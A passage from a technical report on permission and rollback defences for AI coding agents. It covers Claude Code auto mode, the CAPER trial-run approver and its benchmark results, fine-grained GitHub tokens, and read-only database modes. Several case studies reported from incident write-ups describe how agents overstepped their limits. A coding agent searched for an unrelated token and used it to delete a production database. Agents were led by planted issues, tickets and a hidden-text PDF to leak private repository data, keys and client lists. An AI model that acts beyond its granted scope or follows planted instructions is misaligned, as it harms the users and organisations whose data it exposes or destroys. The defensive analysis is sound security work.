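Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. But Yang and colleagues took each sentence from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the limit first, and someone who had thought of it would probably have mentioned it already.

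### Has auto mode defeated the lethal trifecta?

Some people at Anthropic believe that the problem is close to solved. Before the August results came out, Cat Wu said at a public event that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar later wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), who reported both remarks, accepts that auto mode is better than asking a person to approve one command after another, but wants more independent confirmation before he believes the larger claim.

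Willison's main objection concerns malicious code in packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public collections. A project's instructions might list a malicious package as a normal step before running the tests. When the agent follows those instructions, the classifier checks a command that downloads and runs a package, which is routine for developers. The package then collects private data and sends it away, using code that neither the agent nor the classifier has read. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

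The default policy offers some protection by requiring the classifier to block downloading and executing code. But it makes an exception for packages that the project already lists as requirements, because coding would be nearly impossible otherwise. This exception is safe only if every listed package is trustworthy, which the classifier can't establish from a package's name. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) tests auto mode on commands with a similar gap between text and effect, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model. Willison (2026) also reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a successful attack on auto mode in August 2026, although he later agreed that it wasn't a prompt injection in the classic sense.

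In any case, "defeated" is too strong a word, because an agent in auto mode may still have all three parts of the trifecta. Anthropic has made it much less likely that an attacker can use them together, and most of the improvement seems to come from the models. Meta's Rule of Two would still require a person or another reliable check. The classifier is useful, but it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, so it is hardly reliable. Anthropic is more cautious in its documentation than its staff are in their remarks, warning that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In the August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

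## Commands whose text hides what they do: the CAPER experiment

A shell command often runs code its text doesn't show, and malicious packages are one case of this. For example, programmers who use the build tool make type "make clean" to remove files left over from an earlier build. Each project defines such commands in its own Makefile, which determines what "make clean" deletes.

*Shall We Approve?*, by Weiheng Wu and colleagues at Singapore Management University, describes two projects in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. In both, the agent proposes "make clean" and then "make". The commands delete only the build folder in one project, but they delete the source code and the project's recorded history in the other. A reviewer who sees only the request and the commands can't tell the two cases apart. Such cases also occur outside the laboratory.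 Zhong and colleagues found that filters that judge a command by its text rather than its effects contributed to 52 of their 290 reports of misused files.

Weiheng Wu and colleagues built CAPER (short for consequence-aware permission), which runs each command first and then judges it by what it did.

### Running a command before approving it

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network connection. For each shell command, CAPER goes through five steps:

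1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command once under system-call tracing, which records the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the trace into a short report of the files the command changed, the connections it attempted, the output it produced and any passwords or other protected data it read.
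4. A language model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether these effects fall within the task.
5. If the approver allows the command, the container stays as the command left it and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try another way.

In one test, an agent ran a project's own script for checking dependencies. Nothing in the command looked suspicious, but the script read a file of passwords and keys and then tried to contact three outside addresses. The approver blocked it because it did more than check dependencies. The full trace was 165 KB, and the report was 3.4 KB.

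The approver typically takes about three seconds. The snapshot and tracing add half a second to an allowed command, and a rollback brings the added time to about a second and a half.

### The two benchmarks

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 716 tasks set in realistic software projects. It judges an agent by what it did to the project, not by whether it refused. In some tasks, someone has planted instructions in the project's files or tool results. In others, an ordinary request can be fulfilled safely or dangerously. In the rest, something in the project, such as a warning in a README file, shows that the request is unsafe. Across 13 models, harm was almost as common with ordinary requests, which involve no attacker, as with planted instructions (68.3% and 70.1% of the runs in which the model was capable of acting). The CAPER experiment used the 682 tasks that need only shell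 commands.

Weiheng Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. Each task asks the agent to do something routine, such as formatting code, with a tool that comes with the project. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. The harmful code sits in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless twin with the same request, the same command and the same other files, so any reviewer that blocks the twin's command is wrong.

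The table compares CAPER with six existing systems. CARE applies fixed rules to the command's text and uses a model to decide doubtful cases. The next three are classifier models that judge the request and the proposed action. YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent which files each command changed and lets the agent undo the changes, but it doesn't block any commands.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmful commands blocked (YoloFS-Ext) | Harmless twins blocked (YoloFS-Ext) |
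|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |

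CAPER's lead is too large to be due to chance. On YoloFS-Ext, the 95% interval for its harm rate runs from 4% to 15%, while the interval for the best existing system starts at 27%. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and reviewing model. Compared with auto mode, CAPER reduced harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine tenths on YoloFS-Ext.

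TS-Guard did worse than no approval on YoloFS-Ext. It blocked 39% of the agent's commands but rarely the harmful one, and it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

### Why a stricter reviewer doesn't help

If a reviewer receives the same input for a dangerous command and its twin, it can't treat them differently except by chance. If it blocks a share b of the dangerous commands, it will block about the same share of the twins, so its miss rate is 1 − b, its false-block rate is about b, and the two add up to about 100%. Making the reviewer stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate by about the same amount. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Cordon* that a safeguard can't reliably tell a harmful course of events from a valid one if both look identical to it.

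The results fit this closely. For the five systems that judge by text, the last two columns of the table are nearly identical. CAPER's miss rate and false-block rate add up to less than 17%, because its approver receives different reports for the two commands.

Weiheng Wu and colleagues also tested CAPER's approver without the report of a command's observed effects. Harm rose from 7.8% to 17.6%, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the twins. When a model instead read the scripts and predicted the command's effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every compiled program. In this test, running the command mainly helped the approver let harmless work through. A reviewer tuned to trust its own reading of a script might block fewer twins, but it still couldn't read a compiled program.

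YoloFS-Ext deliberately removes every clue from the command, but in ordinary work the text often reveals a lot about what a command does. The 62.7% therefore doesn't estimate how often auto mode lets harm through in normal use. SABER's tasks are more varied, and CAPER's advantage on them is smaller.

Observing the effects also helps less when the agent has to judge them itself. With YoloFS, the agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. In the original tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and accepted this as normal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS because YoloFS normally holds all changes until the user reviews them, and the 35.3% harm rate includes harm that a user could still have rejected.

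### The cost in unfinished work

On YoloFS-Ext, the agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER, compared with 17.6% without approval. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables, and CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver blocked the command, citing data loss. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

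CAPER interfered more with the agent's work on SABER. Safe completions fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with CAPER, while justified refusals and pauses for the user's input rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Tasks in which the agent did no harm but neither finished nor had a good reason to stop rose from 13.7% to 25.5%. In many of the tasks where CAPER prevented harm, the agent thus seems to have left the work unfinished.

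CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the SABER tasks and nearly a quarter of all commands. Some of those blocks were surely correct, but SABER has no harmless counterparts to its tasks, so we can't tell how many were mistakes. The 1.0% false-block rate comes from small projects in which a harmless command has few side effects, so the rate in real work may be much higher.

### How far the results carry

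Each system attempted each task only once, and all the approval tests used the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Without any approval system, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of SABER tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a far bigger gap than any approval system produced. Nobody has tested how much CAPER would help with agents that cause more or less harm than GLM-5.3-Flash.

On SABER, GPT-5.6 Luna stood in for Anthropic's own models as auto mode's classifier. Those models might have done better, but even a stronger model can't infer from a program's name that it will delete a file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) tested auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, which also missed harm hidden inside scripts.

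SABER's scoring also leaves some room for doubt. Weiheng Wu and colleagues revised its rules after finding false alarms, such as a script that counted as executed when the agent had only written it to a file. Under the original rules, the harm rate was 9.0% with CAPER and 16.0% with auto mode, so the revision doesn't explain CAPER's lead. The team also counted only tasks that had a verdict for every approval system, about 580 of the 682, judging from the published percentages.

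More seriously, neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about CAPER. A malicious program could detect that it is running in a sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or delay its damage until later. An attacker could also spread a harmful change over several harmless-looking commands, or plant text in the tool results that the approver reads. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested also looked strong until they faced attacks designed specifically for them.

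### Effects that no rollback can reach

CAPER can undo a command because the changes it needs to undo are all to files inside one container. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A file deleted in CAPER's container meets all three. A payment usually fails the second, because getting the money back depends on somebody else, and a sent message or a leaked password fails the third.

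Waghmare and Sufi examined 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 115 of the 203 tools that change anything into the least reversible class. These are draft ratings, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 73 changed. Of those changes, 67 moved a tool to a less reversible class, so the draft is more likely to understate the problem than to overstate it.

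CAPER avoids irreversible effects by turning the network off during the trial run. The approver still learns of attempted connections, but nothing leaves the container. This also prevents legitimate online work, because CAPER keeps the result of the trial run and doesn't run the command again after approval. An approved command that needed a live connection has already failed.

Weiheng Wu and colleagues suggest allowing requests to selected addresses, such as package repositories, because a rollback removes anything downloaded into the container. However, the request itself may already have sent data out, which a rollback can't undo.

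Many programming tasks need the network. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) found that the official solutions to 36 of 89 benchmark tasks use at least one internet domain. They tested 12 agents under a strict policy that allowed about 200 domains and also limited file writes and privileges. Every agent cost more to run and completed fewer tasks, with completion rates falling by 7 to 18 percentage points. Because the policy combined several limits, the results don't isolate the effect of the network limits, but blocked outgoing requests were the most common kind of refusal.

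The experiment also provides little evidence about online harm, because SABER simulates network services. In its outbound-network category, harm occurred in five of 52 tasks (9.6%) without approval and three (5.8%) with CAPER, too few cases to establish any improvement.

Other designs check outgoing actions before releasing them. *ShellVis* (2026) makes the same distinction between file changes, which a tool can simulate, and network requests, which it may have to stop and show to the user. In Tether, a proxy holds each web request until a fixed policy allows it. Cordon collects messages and other outside actions in an outbox and checks them together with the steps that led to them. Both can prevent a harmful action but cannot recall one after releasing it. An agent also cannot postpone every request, since it needs the answer to a web search before it can choose its next step. *Always-On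 Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that run continuously, found only 27 with any form of rollback, and even fewer that could undo an outside effect such as a payment.

A trial run would add almost nothing for the support assistant. Its database query changes no files, so there would be no changes to report or roll back. Holding its reply in an outbox would let staff read it before the customer does, but, as with any single approval, they couldn't tell from the reply alone whose records it contains.

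## Fine-grained access tokens: the GitHub issue that exposed private repositories

If the support assistant's token gave access only to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, staff wouldn't need to work out whose records a reply contained. The service that holds the data enforces the token's limits, so neither compaction nor a persuasive ticket can remove those limits. But they help much less when an agent has good reason both to read private data and to write in public.

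In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this on GitHub, which hosts both public and private code repositories. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read repositories, handle issues (bug reports and requests) and open pull requests. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally file an issue on a public repository.

### The attack, call by call

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private ones with personal projects and information about the user. The user had connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. An attacker filed an issue in the public repository, and the user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at that repository's open issues.

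The table gives the permission each step would require under GitHub's current fine-grained tokens.

| What the agent did | Permission required | Ordinary reason to grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public repository's issues, including the planted one | None beyond the public read access that every token includes | Sorting bug reports |
| Read files in the private repositories | Contents: read | Answering questions about the user's own projects |
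| Committed text to the public repository | Contents: write | Fixing bugs |
| Opened a pull request there | Pull requests: write | Proposing the fix |

The public pull request contained the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. Invariant Labs found no bug in the server, because the user's credential allowed every call. Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this single server supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so the user didn't have to combine tools from different sources.

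Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call by default. An attentive user might well have stopped the attack at the second row, since a request about a public game gives no reason to open a private repository. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action, but Invariant Labs suspects that many choose "Always Allow" instead.

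Invariant Labs, which offers a scanner and a rule engine for agents, described one run with one model, so the demonstration doesn't establish how often such attacks succeed. Newer models resist planted text far better, but the token would allow the same calls no matter which model made them.

### What a GitHub token can limit

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds of token, neither of which can do more than its owner can. A classic token has broad scopes. The "repo" scope gives access to every personal and organisation repository the owner can reach. GitHub (2026) lists this scope as a requirement for many of the MCP server's tools.

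A fine-grained token has narrower limits:

- It opens the resources of one user or one organisation, and its creator can select individual repositories.
- About 30 repository permissions cover different kinds of resource, such as code, issues, pull requests and stored secrets.
- Each permission has a level, usually read or write, and write always includes read.
- The token can expire on a chosen date or never, unless the organisation sets a maximum lifetime.

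An organisation can also require an administrator to approve the token. Even the narrowest token still lets an agent read every public repository on GitHub. Limiting a token's permissions can therefore keep an agent away from private data or stop it from writing, but the agent can still read text written by strangers.

An expiry date limits how long a stolen or forgotten token stays useful. It does little against a hijacked agent, because Invariant Labs' attack took only one session.

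### Four private repositories and one public one

Suppose a developer maintains a public software library and four private repositories that use it. When someone reports a bug in the library, the developer's AI agent should check how the private code calls the library and then propose a fix in the public repository. The agent has to read the four private repositories and write to the public one, so every permission is justified.

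This setup takes two tokens because GitHub applies a token's permissions to every repository on its list. A single token that could read the private repositories and write to the public one could also write to the private ones. A hijacked agent could then copy data from any of the five repositories to any other, a total of 20 routes. Using one token to read the private repositories and another to write to the public one removes 16 of those routes. The remaining four still allow leaks, one from each private repository to the public one.

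Narrowing the permissions further can't close these four without also blocking the work. An agent's permissions amount to a set T of (resource, operation) pairs, and GitHub allows any call whose pair is in T, regardless of earlier calls. To let the agent read private repository A in one session and write to public repository P in another, T must contain both (A, read) and (P, write). Any T that permits these calls in separate sessions therefore also permits them in the same session.

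An agent that can read m private repositories and write to n public ones has m × n leak paths, in this case 4 × 1. This counts only pairs of repositories. The data can leak through a commit, a pull request or a comment, and a browsing tool would add routes outside GitHub.

The developer can still remove paths by giving up some of the work:

| Access granted | Leak paths within GitHub | Tasks that become impossible |
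|---|---|---|
| Read and write the public repository only | 0 | Checking a bug against the private code; summarising work across all five repositories |
| Read the four private repositories, write nothing | 0 | Pushing a fix, opening a pull request, answering or labelling an issue |
| Read one private repository, write to the public one | 1 | Anything that depends on the other three private repositories |

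A token limited to the public repository would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack without hindering the user's request, which required no private data. But with that token, an agent working on the library bug would have to guess how the private code behaves.

If the agent loses write access, it can still investigate, but a person has to do the posting. Planted text can still distort the agent's answer, and if the agent has a browser, the text could also lead it to send the data out.

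Keeping access to only one private repository reduces the paths from four to one, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the harm by three quarters. If the salary is in that repository, the attacker can still get it. The developer would also have to know beforehand which of the four repositories the next bug will involve.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that does take combinations into account. A program between the agent and the MCP server compares each call with the earlier ones and blocks it if it names a different repository or owner. In the demonstration, the user's request would have tied the session to the game's repository, and the attempt to read a private one would have failed even if nobody had recognised the planted text as an attack.

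The rule forbids much more than leaks, however. It rules out all ten pairs of the five repositories, although six of those pairs are entirely private and so can't expose anything to the public. The other four leak data only if the agent reads the private repository and then writes to the public one. The rule would also stop an agent from consulting the public library's documentation while it works on private code. Invariant Labs writes that the rule maintains full functionality within authorised boundaries, but fixing the library bug crosses those boundaries. In principle, data-flow rules could block only writes to the public repository that follow a read from a private one.

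Some leaks would also get around the rule. The published policy compares the repositories named in tool calls, so calls that name none, such as a search across all of a user's code, need separate handling. A public repository can also hold private material, such as unpublished reports of security flaws, which an agent could copy into a public comment in the same repository. The rule also depends on nothing carrying over between sessions. If the agent keeps notes in a memory file, it can save private data there in one session and publish it in the next.

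### What GitHub has changed since

Invariant Labs wrote that GitHub could not solve the problem with changes to its server alone. GitHub still made this kind of attack harder in August 2025, when it began scanning the MCP server's calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials (GitHub, 2025). The check is on by default, although users can bypass it. It would probably have let through everything in Invariant Labs' pull request, because a salary and a plan to move abroad are ordinary text, not credentials.

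In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an optional Lockdown mode, which instead limits what the agent reads. In public repositories, the agent receives issues and comments only from people with push access (permission to change the code). This should keep out a stranger's planted issue, provided it covers every tool that returns issue text. The tools listed in the announcement read a single issue or its comments, but Invariant Labs' agent went through the list of issues. The same release removes invisible characters and hidden markup by default, which doesn't stop visible instructions.

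Lockdown mode can also stop an agent from doing its job. Many bug reports on a public project come from strangers, and the agent can't sort them if it isn't allowed to read them. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*, the mode has also had a bug that caused everyone's lockdown checks to run with the first user's credentials when several people shared a server.

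A very similar leak turned up in July 2026 in Agentic Workflows, a newer GitHub product that starts an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how the security firm Noma tested a workflow that read newly assigned issues and replied with a comment. The workflow could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma wrote an issue that led the agent to fetch a file from a private repository and post its contents publicly. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that Noma proposed a warning in the documentation, which GitHub had not added.

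GitHub had warned of this route four months earlier in *Under the hood* (2026), which says a hijacked agent could upload secrets to the web or put them in public issues, pull requests and comments. The firewall it describes addresses uploads to the web, but comments are harder to restrict because posting them is often the workflow's purpose.

Noma's workflow also had wider access than the default. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that a workflow can normally read its own repository and public ones, but its operator must authorise access to other private repositories. A GitHub setting can confine the agent to the current repository, which comes close to one repository per session. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes another filter, based on an author's trust level. These settings would help in Noma's case, but an operator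 who has deliberately given a workflow access to other repositories presumably has a task that uses them.

### PocketOS: a token made for domain names

A token can also grant much more access than its owner realises. On 24 April 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms.

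Jer Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a deletion request directly to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the volume that held the production data.

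Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete storage. The backups seemed to be gone too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day reconstructing customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees about the token and the request. He adds that Railway later recovered all the data and that the token was an account token, the broadest kind. Crane had written that every Railway token is effectively root, with full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that a token with the right scope was available, but Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make that choice obvious.

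Each is partly right. According to Railway's *Public API*, a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one environment within a project. These types limit which resources a token can reach, but none limits it to particular operations, such as managing domains. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mishaps, noticed the consequence. The table shows it, assuming Crane's domains belonged to the production environment.

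| Token | Can manage production domains | Can delete the production volume |
|---|---|---|
| Account token, as the agent found | Yes | Yes |
| Project token for production | Yes | Yes |
| Project token for staging | No | No |
| Token for domain operations only, which Railway doesn't offer | Yes | No |

The narrowest token Railway offered for Crane's purpose would therefore still have let the agent delete the database. Railway's newer method lets a user grant an app access to chosen projects, but this doesn't fully solve the problem either. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists access levels that match the viewer, member and admin roles, not individual operations.

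A token limited to domain operations would have prevented the database's deletion, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from looking for credentials or attempting the deletion. OpenCode also used a token it had found in one of Dhuri's tests. With a domain token, an agent could still have removed the addresses that PocketOS's customers use to reach the software. A classifier at Anthropic once blocked an agent that tried to use an overly broad cloud role, but the token the PocketOS agent found already gave it all the access it needed.

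Crane also published the agent's explanation and calls it a confession. In it, the agent admitted to guessing that the deletion would affect only staging and listed the safety rules it had broken. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such explanations afterward and can produce a plausible one whatever the cause.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already did. This change, which doesn't involve tokens, would have helped most, because even an account token could not then have destroyed the data in one request. Like CAPER's rollback, though, an undo period doesn't help against a leak such as the one on GitHub.

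Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived credentials. A fixed set of tools restrains an agent only while it goes through the server, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent there can't go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent bypassed such tools by calling the API directly with a token from a file. GitHub's MCP server, whose users can switch on individual tools, has the same limit. If the agent also has a shell and can read the file that holds the GitHub token, it can do whatever the token allows.

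### Choosing a scope before the task is known

A token created in advance has to cover everything the agent might need, as Christodorescu and colleagues pointed out. To limit a GitHub token to those needs, a user has to choose the repositories, go through the permissions and look up what each operation requires, which is sometimes several permissions. A user can have at most 50 fine-grained tokens, so creating a separate one for every kind of task may not be possible. The MCP server's documentation gives little help with the choice, advising users to "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools".

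A token that is too narrow fails straight away, often with an unhelpful error, while one that is too broad works until there is an accident or an attack. This pushes even careful people towards broad tokens. In the Railway forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao couldn't get a workspace token to work, and the answer was to use a broader account token. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* reports that, as of July 2026, an ordinary command for viewing a pull request failed with a fine-grained token in some private repositories, because the token couldn't be given permission to read test results.

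Users also can't use fine-grained tokens to contribute to public projects where they aren't members, which is how a lot of open-source work happens. GitHub directs those users to classic tokens. Unless they choose a scope limited to public repositories, the token they create to work on someone else's project also gives access to all their own private repositories.

A harness could avoid some of this by issuing a new token for each task, after the user has made the request but before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. If the user asked the agent to look at the game's issues, the token would cover only the game's repository. A person or model would still have to translate the request into permissions, and many tasks turn out to need more access than the request implied. The harness would then have to decide whether to widen the token partway through the task, when the agent asking for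 more access may already have read an attacker's text. For the library bug, even a token with exactly the permissions the task needs would leave all four leak paths open.

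## Read-only access: Supabase's database, Notion's search and Claude's web fetch

Removing the agent's write access would close those four paths, because each ends with a write to the public repository. But read-only access guarantees only that an agent can't change data (integrity). Whether private data stays private (confidentiality) depends on everything else the agent can reach.

Read-only access is easy to confuse with protection against leaks because it sometimes prevents them. If an agent can pass a secret to an attacker only by writing it into the same database, a ban on writing also stops the leak. This was true in a 2025 demonstration on Supabase, a company that provides databases for apps.

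### Secrets written into a support ticket

Supabase's MCP server lets a coding agent query and change a developer's database. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis built a small support system on Supabase and connected the coding agent Cursor to it. According to Tansive, whose software runs agents' tools, the database had a table for tickets, one for their messages, and one called integration_tokens that held secret keys for other services.

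Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* how the developer then asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, one of which contained a planted instruction. The table shows where the data went at each step and what Supabase's read-only mode would do there.

| Step | Database operation | With the agent in read-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker posts a message in a support ticket | Write, by the attacker | Still possible, since the mode restricts only the agent |
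| The agent lists the latest tickets for the developer | Read the messages | Allowed |
| The agent follows the planted text and looks up the keys | Read integration_tokens | Allowed |
| The agent adds the keys to the ticket as a new message | Write to the messages | Blocked |
| The attacker opens the ticket | Read, by the attacker | The keys aren't there |

The third step worked because the agent connected as service_role, an account exempt from Supabase's row-level security. Row-level security is a set of database rules that determine which rows each user can see, and it kept customers from seeing the keys.

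Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that the MCP server bypasses row-level security, but concedes that a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. Although the distinction made no difference to the keys, it matters for deciding what to repair, because a connection without the exemption could have stopped the attack at the third step. Supabase also reported that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

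Before the demonstration became widely known, Supabase relied partly on semantic guardrails. It wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found when they attacked such defences more persistently.

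### What read-only mode blocks

In read-only mode, the server runs the agent's queries as a database user without permission to write, so the database blocks the fourth step.

Not every read-only server is as strict. Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in a reference MCP server for Postgres, the database system Supabase uses. The server was supposed to be read-only, but the flaw let arbitrary SQL run. An operator needs to know which program enforces the restriction, because a permission inside the database is harder to get around than a check in the program that passes queries to it.

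Read-only mode also removes much of what developers want from such an agent. According to Supabase's documentation, the mode blocks writes through ordinary queries and disables 11 tools. The agent can no longer change the database's structure, publish server code, start or restore a project, or alter storage settings. It can still inspect tables, read logs and look for performance problems. For example, it could work out that a slow query needs an index and draft the command, but the developer would have to run it.

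One of the disabled tools creates a branch, a separate copy of the database's structure for development. Supabase's main advice is to connect agents to development databases or branches and never to production data, but an agent in read-only mode can't create a branch itself, so someone has to do it first.

Keeping the agent away from production data would protect the keys better than read-only mode does, because the agent could reach nothing worth stealing. But the developer in the demonstration wanted to see the latest support tickets, which are production data. Supabase also acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI have no separate development database.

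### How the leak comes back

Read-only mode stops the fourth step but not the third, which puts the keys in the model's context. Any other tool that can send data out could then leak them. A coding agent usually has several of these tools, such as a shell, a browser or a second MCP server.

Zenity Labs demonstrated such a leak, also against Cursor, in which the agent wrote nothing to the company's own systems. Willison summarises the attack in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Many companies automatically turn customers' emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. When Cursor's agent read a planted ticket, the ticket made it search the developer's code for an access token and then open a web address that contained the token. The attack worked at least some of the time.

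Supabase similarly says that prompt injection remains the number one concern even in read-only mode. In its example, planted text makes the agent print customers' personal data. That alone may not disclose anything to an outsider, since the developer who sees the output may be entitled to the data. Whether the data leaks depends on what else processes the output. If the program that displays it also loads images, for instance, the agent's answer can be used to send the data out.

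An operator who turns on read-only mode still has to list every tool in the same session. The database setting can't do this because the database has no information about the agent's browser. Fine-grained tokens have the same limitation because each one controls access to only one service.

### Why asking for a page sends information

A web address has two main parts. The first identifies the server, and the second specifies the page. To fetch the page, the agent's harness connects to the server and sends it the second part. The server needs this part to respond, and most servers also log the requests they get.

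Web software distinguishes between GET requests, which ask for a page, and POST requests, which submit something, such as a completed form. A tool that can send only GET requests counts as read-only, but each request still sends the server the address the agent asked for. When the support assistant opens a courier's tracking page, that address contains the parcel number, which the courier needs to find the parcel.

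Ordinary web use sends information out all the time, usually to a party that should have it. This becomes dangerous when an attacker controls the server and the model writes the address. The model can put anything in its context into the part of the address after the server's name, such as a customer's name where a parcel number would normally go. The attacker receives the data when the request arrives, even if the server has no page at that address.

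### Notion's search tool

Version 3.0 of Notion, a program companies use for notes, documents and databases, came out in September 2025 with AI agents. A day later, Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity published a way to steal data through the agents' search tool. Willison also describes this attack.

The attack began with a PDF that contained instructions in white text on a white background. The Decoder reports that the PDF was disguised as a customer feedback report. When a user asked for a summary, the agent read the company's client list, combined each client's name and revenue into one string, and put that string in a web address for a server that Raghuram controlled. It then passed the address to the search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so it contacted the server, which recorded the request.

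The agent had permission for everything it did, because it acted with the user's rights and the user was allowed to see the client list and search the web. Limiting the agent to read-only access to the list would have made no difference.

Willison suggested that Notion could close this route for the time being by making the search tool accept only search terms. Search terms also leave the company, but they go to the search provider rather than to a server the attacker chooses. With this change, users could no longer give the agent a web address to read through that tool. Notion's agents could also connect to services such as GitHub and Gmail, each of which might offer another way to send data out.

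The Decoder's headline reports a security update after the demonstration. Notion later listed web search among the risks, described layered guardrails and permissions that users manage, and advised users to be careful with unfamiliar files. That advice is hard to follow when the job is reading other people's files, because someone who receives a customer's feedback has little choice but to open it.

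### An agent that may not write its own addresses

Anthropic had released a web fetch tool for developers a few days before Notion 3.0, with a rule that addresses this weakness directly. Claude may not construct addresses. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that it can fetch only an address that has already appeared in the conversation, in one of three places:

- a message from the user;
- the result of one of the developer's own tools;
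- the result of an earlier web search or web fetch.

A program outside the model enforces the rule. The rule would have stopped an attack like the one on Notion, because an address containing a client list would not have appeared anywhere before the model wrote it. Unlike a permission to use the tool, the rule depends on where the address in the request came from.

Anthropic warned from the start that some risk remained, and recommended the tool only for trusted environments or data that isn't sensitive. Willison immediately noticed that an address written by a stranger can pass as one supplied by the user, because many applications paste emails or documents into the message labeled as the user's. But such an address can't contain private data that the stranger doesn't already have. When Willison tried to make the Claude chat app send data to an address it had composed itself, the rule blocked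 the attempt.

The third source on the list turned out to be more useful to an attacker. If Claude may fetch any link on a page it has fetched, the owner of a website decides which addresses Claude can choose from next. The addresses don't have to contain private data, because the ones Claude chooses can reveal it.

### Spelling out a name by following links

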